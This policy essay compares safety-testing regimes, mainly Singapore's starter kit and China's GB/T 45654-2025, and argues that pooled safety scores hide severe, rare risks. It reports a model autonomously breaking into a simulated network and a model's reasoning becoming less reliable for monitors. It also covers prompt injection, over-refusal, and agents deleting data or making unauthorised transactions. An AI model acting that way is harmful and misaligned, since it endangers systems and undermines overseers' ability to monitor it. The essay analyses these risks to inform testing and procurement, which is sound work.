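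Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall score with minimum requirements. It offers 1,600 prompts on topics such as security, specialised advice and political content, and its default threshold is 95% safe responses. A chatbot that received every prompt could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. But a single answer that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation, whatever the overall score. The kit similarly warns that a product with 99% correct answers may pass its accuracy threshold even though the remaining 1% are dangerous.

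This flexibility creates problems for buyers. IMDA says that a product that meets the thresholds its supplier set has achieved "baseline safety and reliability", which is itself a safety label. One supplier could require 99% accuracy and another 80%, and both could use the phrase, so a buyer would need to ask for the thresholds as well as the results. A supplier can also decide that a risk hardly applies. In the kit's own example of a medical chatbot, data leakage "could be less of a concern" because only staff use the product. Many hospitals would disagree, since a receptionist should not be able to read every patient's psychiatric history. The kit recommends at least a small test of these lesser risks, and elsewhere it tells companies to check whether a product retrieves documents that a user is not entitled to see.

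The kit largely leaves agents' actions for a later version. It mentions filters that check an agent's commands before they run, and it treats a product as riskier if its output triggers automatic actions. But none of the five tests measures how often an agent takes a harmful step. The refund agent in the earlier tender could pass all five and still send refunds to the wrong people. IMDA refers companies to separate guidance on agents, including a governance framework published in 2026.

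### What companies chose to test

Much of the kit's practical advice came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, including banks, a hospital and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the 17 applications served the organisations' own staff, and a person checked or acted on the output in 12 of the 17.

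Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, though a brochure could have described all of their tests as "safety testing". According to the AI Verify Foundation, the most common choices were inaccurate or unstable answers, breaches of rules specific to the use, and unsafe content. One risk for a fact-checking service was that attackers would trick it into labelling scam messages as authentic. A Malaysian customer service chatbot had to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport measured how often its assistant refused questions it should have answered.

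Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to test for unsafe content in products for the public. A general benchmark contains no questions about a particular bank's internal documents, so testers usually wrote their own questions or generated them with another AI model. Buyers can therefore learn only a limited amount from published scores, including those in the model rankings discussed earlier. Custom questions also make testing more expensive, and most companies lack the specialist help that the pilot's participants had.

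Even a result for a single risk may need to be broken down, as one test from the pilot shows. A manufacturer wanted to know whether its internal chatbot would reveal confidential product specifications. IMDA reports that the safeguards could pass in English and fail in Chinese. The company's staff used both languages, and an average over the two would have hidden the gap.

The pilot is good evidence of what companies wanted to test and how they did it, but the organisers did not ask to see the results, so it doesn't show how often the products failed or whether testing made them safer. It also provides little evidence about unsafe actions, because only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work.

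### China's 31 risks

China's checklist is part of its regulation of AI services for the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the system under which their providers file with the authorities. The standard draws on National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, which has almost the same requirements. The 2024 document told providers to assess their own services, or hire someone to do it, and submit a report when they filed.

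The titles use the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly uses "safety" in its translation of the 2024 document, although the Chinese authors used "security" in their English title. CSET also translated the 2025 standard, and explains in a note that its authors are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Neither English word fits very well, because the first risk on the list is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which an American or British company would probably not call a safety problem or a security flaw.

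The 31 risks fall into five groups. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk. The last column of the table assumes that the provider wrote exactly 2,000 questions, with only the minimum for one group. It gives the average score of a service that failed every question in that group and passed all the others.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Average score if the whole group fails |
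| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 | 80% |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 77.5% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 | 95% |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | 93% |
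| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers | 20 | 98% |

Political content gets the most attention and dominates the first group of risks. Providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in that group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The State Administration for Market Regulation sets no minimum number of keywords for trade secrets, privacy or inaccuracy.

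Accuracy is a much smaller part of the requirements. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, but an assessor only has to check that these measures exist. False statements can also count as failures under "false and harmful information" or, in services such as medical or financial information, as content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The invented West Ham match might not count, because it was neither a scientific error nor an obvious departure from mainstream opinion, although a true but unpopular statement might count.

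### How the Chinese tests work

To test the answers, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the provider's collection. People check one set of answers, and software checks another. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A second test concerns refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, covering the first two groups of risks, and at least 500 that it should answer. The assessor draws 300 or more from each set. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second.

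The questions a service should answer include ones about China's political system, history and revered martyrs, as well as gender and health, so a service that refused to discuss politics would fail. The test handles over-refusal better than Microsoft's safety ranking does, because a provider can't make up for refusing harmless questions by refusing more of the harmful ones.

The limits are stricter for training data than for answers. A provider may not use any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers every risk except the two in the last group. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be acceptable, and the threshold rises to 98% in a larger check by software. The stricter limits for training data are reasonable because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, while most training data are ordinary text.

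The rules for combining results have also changed. Under TC260-003, a provider recorded whether it met each provision, then concluded that the requirements overall were fully met, partially met or not met at all. A provider that failed one provision and a provider that passed only one would both have reported "partially met", although the authorities could read the separate results in the report. Under the 2025 standard, each group of requirements gets its own verdict instead. To pass the group on answers, a service has to meet the 90% mark and both refusal limits. Good results can offset bad ones only within the 90% test.

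### Passing with one bad failure

A service can pass that test despite failing completely on one kind of risk. Suppose it reveals confidential information in response to every question about trade secrets, privacy and personal data. With the minimum of 20 questions on each, these make up 60 of the 2,000 questions, or 3%. If the service answers the rest acceptably, it will score about 97%, well above the pass mark.

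Providers can also influence the weights, because the minimums for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions. A provider could expand its collection to 3,000 by adding questions on subjects its service handles well. If the service then failed every question in the last three groups and passed the rest, it would still score 90.7% on average. The pass mark alone would not catch this, but an assessor might object because the standard requires a representative collection, and a separate check on intellectual property would catch part of the problem.

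Singapore's approach has almost the opposite weakness, because each risk has its own result but the company decides how strict to be. The table compares how several bad products would fare under the two checklists.

| Product | Singapore's Starter Kit | China's GB/T 45654-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals every trade secret that testers ask for | Fails, unless the company treats leakage as unimportant or sets a very weak threshold | Can pass |
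| Gives wrong answers to 30% of ordinary factual questions | Passes only if the company accepts that rate | Can pass, because ordinary accuracy has no pass mark |
| Refuses 20% of harmless questions | Depends on the company's threshold | Fails |
| Produces sexual content involving a child in one test | Fails | Can pass this test, whatever other laws apply |
| Deletes a customer's database | Not tested | Not tested |

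A bank comparing two products would learn from the Chinese checklist that both had met the same limits on refusals, but perhaps nothing useful about leaks. The Singaporean checklist could show how each product handled the bank's own records, if both suppliers ran similar tests and shared the results.

### Weapons and loss of control

In TC260-003, National Technical Committee 260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It did not attach a test to any of these severe but rare risks. The 2025 standard omits the passage, and none of its 31 risks is specifically about weapons. A question about making a nerve agent could fall under terrorism or harm to health, but a provider doesn't have to include one.

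China addresses the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI in a separate AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The framework recommends precautions but, unlike the standard, does not set pass marks for a product. Someone who knew only that a service had met the national "safety" standard could not tell whether anyone had tested it for either danger.

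Singapore's kit includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under undesirable content. Its tests show whether a product will give a dangerous reply, which is useful to a company running a public chatbot. They don't measure how much a model could help a capable attacker, or whether people could still correct or stop the model.

### Training to the list

A provider that knows the checklist in advance can concentrate on passing it. The Chinese standard partly encourages this. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests that providers could improve a model by collecting questions that provoke risky answers, using them to adjust the model and then testing it again. It does not require providers to keep those questions separate from the ones they use for assessment, so a model could learn to handle the test questions without becoming much safer on others. Providers must update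 the test questions every month, which should reduce the problem, but they also write the updates themselves.

There is no good public evidence on whether this happens. Neither Chinese document requires providers to publish their scores, so outsiders can't compare results on the official questions with results on new ones. It is also unclear how strictly the authorities apply the standard. The introduction to CSET's translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation text questions whether the tougher rules, such as those on copyrighted training data, can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, among others, helped draft the standard. Their involvement may have made it more practical, but it also gave them a say in their own obligations.

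### Why a fixed list can still help

Companies without a list often overlook risks. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, did not know where to begin when it joined a testing programme with IMDA. It worked through how customers used the product and identified three main dangers: wrong emissions figures, attackers getting the system to report zero emissions, and leaks of clients' data. Hallucination, the risk that the American city did not consider when it bought a chatbot, is the first item on Singapore's list.

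Compulsory lists can go further, because companies may skip a test even when they know about the risk. A Chinese provider must test for over-refusal, check its model for hidden backdoors and put somebody in charge of intellectual property, whether or not its customers ask. National pass marks also spare a small provider from deciding what is good enough, a problem faced by the city employee who received an accuracy figure and could not interpret it.

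Grouping tests under one title doesn't have to hide their separate results. Singapore puts five kinds of test under "safety and reliability" and still keeps their results apart. China could keep its standard's name, list of risks and 90% mark while also requiring a minimum score for each of the 31 risks. That would need more questions. The 20 questions on trade secrets contribute only about ten to a sample of 1,000, which is too few to distinguish a service that fails one time in ten from one that fails three times in ten. With 100 questions on each risk, an assessor would have to check 3,100 answers, about three times the current minimum for the manual check.

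## Whether broad safety labels crowd out severe but rare risks

Broad safety labels could crowd out severe but rare risks in two ways. First, a total score can give one disaster the same weight as one wrong date. A service can reveal every trade secret that testers ask for and still pass China's 90% test, because so few of the questions concern trade secrets. A harm that seldom or never happens has even less effect on a total. Second, officials who have dealt with "safety" might assume that they have also dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. The first effect is easy to demonstrate. There is less evidence about the second, and most of it concerns the opposite fear, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms.

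### A million uses and one disaster

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent a million times in a year. The agent makes 20,000 factual errors, which cost $10 each to correct, and takes one destructive action, which costs $5 million. If the company counts all failures together, it records 20,001 failures and a pass rate of 97.9999%. It then has to choose between two improvements.

| Improvement | Failures avoided | Rise in pass rate | Money saved |
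| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the factual errors | 10,000 | 1 percentage point | $100,000 |
| Prevent the destructive action | 1 | 0.0001 percentage points | $5 million |

Halving the errors raises the pass rate 10,000 times as much as preventing the destructive action does, but saves only a fiftieth as much money. A manager whose bonus depends on the pass rate would choose to halve the errors. Most reports would not show any gain from preventing the destructive action, because the pass rate rounds to 98.0% either way.

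The obvious correction is to add up losses instead of failures, but this requires estimating how often the destructive action happens. One event in a million uses is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 40 million to more than five in a million, which puts the expected cost of a million uses between about $130,000 and $28 million. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the $100,000 the company would save by halving its factual errors, so concentrating on those errors would be a mistake in this example. It would be an understandable one, because the company knows the cost of its factual errors far more precisely.

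Before the disaster happens, the company knows less still. The earlier figure of 300 failure-free tasks for a one-in-100 failure comes from a general formula for 95% confidence, in which p is the failure rate:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million tasks requires about three million representative tasks without a single failure. Run one after another at one minute each, those tasks would take nearly six years. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks would have about one chance in 1,000 of encountering a one-in-a-million failure, so a perfect result provides almost no evidence about whether that failure will happen.

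Sceptics about rare risks can use the same arithmetic. Preventing the destructive action saves more than halving the errors only if the action would otherwise happen more than once in 50 million uses, and no affordable test could establish that. Anyone can make a rare risk dominate a calculation by assuming a huge loss and a probability that nobody can check. But the company may not need to know the probability. If removing the agent's permission to delete records costs a few hundred dollars, the precaution is worthwhile even if the danger is thousands of times rarer than it looks.

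### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Most published benchmarks resemble the company's pooled count. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences, and a preprint library, for papers that mentioned a benchmark together with a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". After removing irrelevant papers by hand, they classified the rest in batches, and a second team member checked each classification. They found no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

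| What Yu and colleagues found | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test only known risks that the designers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, with no continuing conversation | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled justification for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 174 count all failures equally, however severe. Of the 36 that grade severity, 14 base their levels on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The levels in the other 22 come from their designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis.

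A test's designers can also sort risks by severity and then leave severity out of the final score. AIR-Bench, the large refusal test that the AI Safety Index uses, arranges its risks to match the tiers of the EU's AI Act, which run from minimal to unacceptable. But its main result is the share of requests that a model refuses, so refusing a request from the lowest tier counts as much as refusing one from the highest.

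The 81% of benchmarks that test for known risks cover severe risks as well as mild ones. A fixed question about making a nerve agent belongs in that group, as does a fixed request for an insult. The figure shows how few benchmarks look for unexpected failures. Another 33 search for new forms of a risk that researchers already expect, such as fresh jailbreaks. Five take a problem that specialists elsewhere understand well, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and treat it as a safety concern. Only two try to discover failures that nobody anticipated, so a severe risk that nobody has listed would have to turn up in one of them. They do this by, for example, letting several AI agents interact and watching for herd behaviour.

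Yu and colleagues selected benchmarks until they stopped finding new patterns. This is a good way to discover what kinds of weakness exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the true shares across all safety benchmarks could be somewhat different. The review also uses Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, which means it includes tests of bias and privacy whose designers may never have meant to measure catastrophic risk. Because it covers published papers, it may leave out much of the testing for dangerous capabilities that companies and governments do themselves.

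### From a score to an expected loss

Yu and colleagues also estimated what benchmark scores imply for a product in use. For each of several models, they multiplied the share of AIR-Bench requests that the model did not refuse by how often people make such requests, based on a collection of about a million real conversations. The table applies their figures for Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, to a million requests.

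| Subject | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 91.0% | 0.14% | 130 |
| Violence and extremism | 82.8% | 0.79% | 1,400 |
| Sexual content | 68.8% | 5.93% | 18,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are fairly close, but the model would let through about 14 times as many sexual requests because people make so many more of them. Counting the requests that get through helps a company plan its moderation, but it also makes the neglect of rare risks worse. An analyst using these figures would put nearly all the effort into sexual content and almost none into self-harm, although one reply that encourages a suicide may do more damage than thousands of erotic stories.

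Yu and colleagues recognise this and add a third term:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Suppose, for example, that about one in 100 requests to a model is a jailbreak attempt, about one in 100 of those attempts gets it to reproduce copyrighted text, and about one in 1,000 alleged infringements leads to a lawsuit. A platform with 1,000 daily users, each making ten requests a day, handles about 3.65 million requests a year. With a typical American court award of about $32,000, its expected liability is roughly $10,000 a year.

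The estimate is deliberately rough, and Yu and colleagues encourage readers to substitute their own numbers. It uses a "typical" award of $32,000. Most of the 202 awards in their data fall between $345 and $2.9 million, and $32,000 is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. But expected loss depends on the average award, which a few very large awards raise. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, as the published range suggests, the average would be around $400,000 and the expected liability about 13 times higher, at some $130,000 a year. Yu and colleagues say that they wanted to show ordinary exposure instead of a worst case, but using the typical award leaves out most of the severity that the calculation was meant to account for.

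Nobody has comparable data for the gravest risks, since there are no past awards for pandemics that AI helped to cause. Some safety researchers go further and argue that probabilities are the wrong tool for AI, because its failures arise from interactions between people, software and institutions rather than from parts that break at a steady rate. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers calculate probabilities anyway, treat them as incomplete and add a margin for what they have missed. They suggest similarly treating the failure rate measured on a benchmark as the lowest plausible rate in real use.

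### A capability that content tests do not detect

Some severe risks never enter a failure count, because the model does exactly what someone asked it to do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The institute had given the network stronger defences than its previous test network and had not planted a way in. The network's design had also gone through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

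A buyer who compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary safety tests would not have expected Astra to pose a severe cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as Sol or better in every category of difficult requests drawn from real use. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, lose data or make unauthorised transactions, and it scored 99.79% on resisting instructions hidden in other people's documents, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Any sensible composite of these results would rate Astra as the safer model, and for those failures it probably is. Yet Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

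Accuracy tests would also miss this. How accurately a model recalls historical dates may not indicate how well it can break into computer systems. A successful intrusion would even raise the model's score on a test of hacking skill.

The British results describe what the models can do under favourable conditions. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its public products, and warns that the results don't reflect performance with them on. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations in general to reassess their resilience. An attack using Astra can hit a hospital that never bought it, and a customer's count of its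 own failures would not include that attack.

A broad safety label can draw attention to a severe risk, as long as the findings under it are reported separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which introduced Astra to the public, begins with the cybersecurity rating. The system card also lists among its headline findings that Astra's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide for people monitoring the model.

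### Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed the oil industry what can happen when managers rely on the wrong safety number. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that helped to make petrol overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack into the open, where the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

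BP had measured safety at the refinery largely by its personal injury rate. That rate had improved, and in 2004 it was far below the industry average, although three workers died in accidents at the site that year. An injury rate mostly reflects common events such as falls, cuts and strained backs. A corroded pipe, a broken gauge or a tower that operators routinely overfill hardly affects it as long as nobody gets hurt.

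After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007 the Baker Panel reported that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of process safety, the industry's term for controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. This mistake and a poor understanding of process safety had produced a "false sense of confidence". The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the accident and reached much the same conclusion.

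The BP explosion is probably the best-documented case of a broad idea of safety hiding a severe risk. The injury figures affected what managers believed and paid attention to. But it is one case, and investigators examined it with hindsight. They also found spending cuts, old equipment and tired staff, so a better indicator might not have prevented the explosion. BP also used injury figures to judge the risk of an explosion, rather than combining the two into one score. This is like inferring from a chatbot's politeness that it could not help with a cyberattack.

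The industry responded by measuring the two separately. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published process safety indicators in four tiers. The top two count leaks of dangerous material, grouped by severity. The third counts times when a process went outside its safe limits or a last line of defence had to operate. The fourth covers routine safety work, such as whether a site finished its inspections on time. Explosions are too rare to count usefully, so the lower tiers count the events and lapses that tend to come before them.

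AI companies have begun to collect something similar. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI counted how often its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol. A customer could also count how often an agent tried to do something its permissions blocked. People could learn from either count before an agent did serious damage, such as deleting a database. It is less clear which small events precede disasters involving weapons or loss of control, so companies have to depend more on capability tests for those risks.

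### Whether minor accidents predict fatal ones

A pooled count would do little harm if frequent failures were a reliable warning of rare ones. Many safety managers have believed they are since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If those proportions were fixed, a company could prevent deaths by preventing minor injuries.

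Later studies disagree. The strongest support for Heinrich comes from Yorio and Moore (2018), who found that among more than 25,000 American mining sites, those with more lesser injuries were more likely to have a death later. The relationship depended on how they defined a lesser injury. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction moved in opposite directions over the years. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates.

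Part of the disagreement may come from reporting. A careful airline encourages its pilots to report every incident, which makes its record look worse than a careless airline's. The type of accident also matters, because small failures seem to be useful warnings when they share a cause with large ones. A mine vehicle that breaks someone's foot could later kill someone, so the minor injury is a warning. But a worker's slip on refinery stairs is not evidence about the level of liquid in a tower.

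Applied to AI, this would mean that an agent that often deletes the wrong file is more likely to delete the wrong database one day, so a buyer should treat the small deletions as a warning. An invented football match is not a warning of that risk. Wang and colleagues found weak correlations between tests of agent safety, which suggests that even failures that look related may have little in common. A pooled score mixes failures that help predict severe ones with failures that don't, and the second group may be far larger.

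### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Public debate has mostly focused on the opposite concern, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from other risks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm, and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, also quotes a *Washington Post* piece whose critics complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar concerns. One said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes a vivid story, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

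In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three included participants in the United States, and the second also included participants in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

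If stories about extinction distract people from immediate harms, people who read them should be less concerned about those harms than the control group is. The table shows the differences between the two groups' ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Final experiment, June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
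| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction theory. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger final experiment. The rise of 0.18 in February was clearly significant and suggests that reading about one danger can make people more alert to another, but the corresponding result in June was weaker. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

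The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every risk as serious, whereas an agency with two testers has to choose which risks to test for. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions only once, straight after the reading, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage would do. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

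The experiments also did not test whether giving a product a single safety grade changes how much people worry about a specific risk, such as cyberattacks. They did find that participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. This may not reflect what participants really thought, because a ten-point scale leaves little room to distinguish between very severe harms. But if people do tend to treat all serious-sounding harms as equally serious, a label that combines those harms will not correct this.

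### A small share and a displaced one

Another way to measure attention is to check which risks documents cover. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 43 lists of AI risks. About half mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or other mass harm, slightly more than mentioned misinformation. The documents that buyers and suppliers use cover severe risks less. Weapons account for one of NIST's twelve risks for generative AI, one of AILuminate's twelve hazards and none of the 31 risks in China's standard. None of the three has an entry for loss of control.

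A risk's small share of attention doesn't show that a broad safety label crowded it out. That would require evidence that the risk would have received more attention without the label. The 2025 version of China's standard dropped an earlier warning about weapons, which could reflect crowding out, but officials may have left that subject to China's separate framework. When Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, they kept the severe risks and dropped bias or passed over it, which is the opposite of what the crowding-out theory predicts.

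Research figures can be misread in the same way. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety, and that the number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. A subject's share of a growing field can fall even as more researchers work on it. If 30 of 100 safety papers dealt with catastrophic risks one year and 80 of 400 did five years later, their share would have fallen from 30% to 20% while their number more than doubled. Those totals would be consistent both with a critic's claim that catastrophic risks were being crowded out and with a supporter's claim that the broad field had brought in 50 papers that nobody would otherwise have written.

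Research funding is even harder to interpret. Funders often describe a grant simply as "AI safety", so grant totals don't show how much money went to preventing pandemics rather than insults. This makes it difficult to tell whether the broad label is drawing funding away from severe risks.

Researchers could study crowding out by asking officials to allocate 100 hours of testing for a product, showing some of them a single safety score and others the separate results behind it. If the officials who saw the single score allocated fewer hours to dangerous capabilities, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that labels distort attention rests mainly on the Texas City case and on the incentives created by how scores are calculated.

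### Support for a broad cause

Some people think a broad label helps severe risks get attention, because concern about one danger from AI tends to strengthen concern about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument and cites Hoes and Gilardi's results in support. It accepts that one worry sometimes distracts from another, but holds that people should generally assume claims of such distraction are false.

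Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The authors work for advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but also a reason to want an honest answer. If they are right, talking about everyday harms could attract supporters whom a campaign about catastrophe alone would not reach.

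These supporters are less certain to back measures against catastrophe. Parents who join a campaign because a chatbot encouraged their child's eating disorder may want age limits but have no opinion on whether a government should test models for hacking skills. Grouping these issues under one label can also do damage if hostility to "woke AI" spreads to work on bioweapons risks, as one of Albergotti's sources feared.

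Members of a coalition can campaign under one name and still ask for different things, and some legislatures have now passed separate laws on catastrophic risk. But tests for different failures share a limited budget, so time spent checking a chatbot for insults cannot be spent checking whether it can break into a network. Whoever sets the budget has to compare the two, and a pass rate that counts them equally will favour testing for insults.

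## Rules and contracts that treat failures separately

A buyer that sets a separate requirement for each failure does not have to decide how many insults equal one wrong payment. Separate requirements also prevent a supplier from making up for unsafe actions with a better filter, as Birch did in the council's tender.

The easiest way to separate failures is to ask for a profile, which lists each result beside the test that produced it. Any supplier with a composite score already has these figures. A profile can show that a product is weak at preventing leaks, but two officials could read the same profile and pick different products. Setting minimum scores leaves less to their judgment, because any product that falls below one is ruled out. The buyer should base these minimums on tests that match the job, since a result from a weapons quiz won't help it choose a payroll assistant. It can also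 sort failures of one kind by severity, so that a wrong appeal deadline counts more than a wrong opening time. The contract can then attach a different remedy to each failure.

### Two systems for one benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants two products. One is a chatbot that explains the rules to the public and has no access to anyone's records. The other is an agent that helps clerks by summarising case files and changing claimants' addresses and bank details. The office might set these requirements.

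| | Advice chatbot | Payment-record agent | Why they differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | Under 3% of answers contain an error that could affect a claim | Under 5% of case summaries do | Claimants act on the chatbot's answers, while clerks check the agent's summaries against the file |
| Offensive content | Under 1% of replies, even to users who provoke it | No separate floor | The agent sends claimants only fixed letters |
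| Data leakage | No connection to claimants' records | No success in 3,000 attempts to open the wrong person's record | The agent can't work without the records |
| Unsafe action | No tools | Under 0.1% of tasks stop or redirect a payment by mistake | Only the agent can move money |
| Over-refusal | Under 5% of harmless questions | Under 20% of valid requests | A clerk can handle whatever the agent declines |

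Although some of the agent's floors are stricter than the chatbot's, the agent is allowed to refuse four times as often, because a refusal delays a clerk by a few minutes, whereas a claimant who gets no answer from the chatbot may give up on a benefit.

To check the chatbot's accuracy, the office asks it 1,000 real questions and accepts at most 20 serious errors. A 3% error rate would mean 30 errors on average, but a chatbot with that rate could make fewer by chance. A result of 20 or fewer gives the office 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%. For the agent, the office runs 3,000 simulated tasks and accepts no mistaken payments.

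Suppose one supplier offers the same model for both jobs. As a chatbot, it makes 15 serious errors in 1,000 answers and passes the accuracy test with 98.5%. As an agent, it makes two mistaken payments in 3,000 tasks and fails the payment test with 99.93%. A buyer who saw only the percentages would probably think the agent's result was better.

Even a perfect test would not make the agent safe enough, because if the office changes 200,000 records a year, an error rate just under 0.1% would still allow almost 200 mistaken payments. So the office also requires a clerk to approve every change of bank details. If clerks catch 95% of the mistakes, no more than about ten a year will get through, though clerks who approve hundreds of correct changes a day may stop looking closely. A two-day delay before the new account receives any money would give claimants time to object.

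Severity tiers keep the payment floor workable. If a misspelt street name counted as an unsafe action, the office would have to reject almost every agent or accept some that redirect payments. With tiers, the office can allow spelling mistakes in up to 1% of tasks and apply the zero-failure test only to changes that affect money.

The contract would then follow the same divisions:

- For a wrong answer, the supplier corrects the chatbot within five days and pays for contacting the people it misled.
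- For a leak, the supplier tells the office within 24 hours and covers the resulting claims.
- For a mistaken payment, the supplier restores the record and repays the money, and the office may withdraw the agent's permission to change records.

That last remedy would let the agent keep summarising files while the supplier fixed the fault. If the contract's only remedy were to suspend an "unsafe" system, using it would stop the summaries too.

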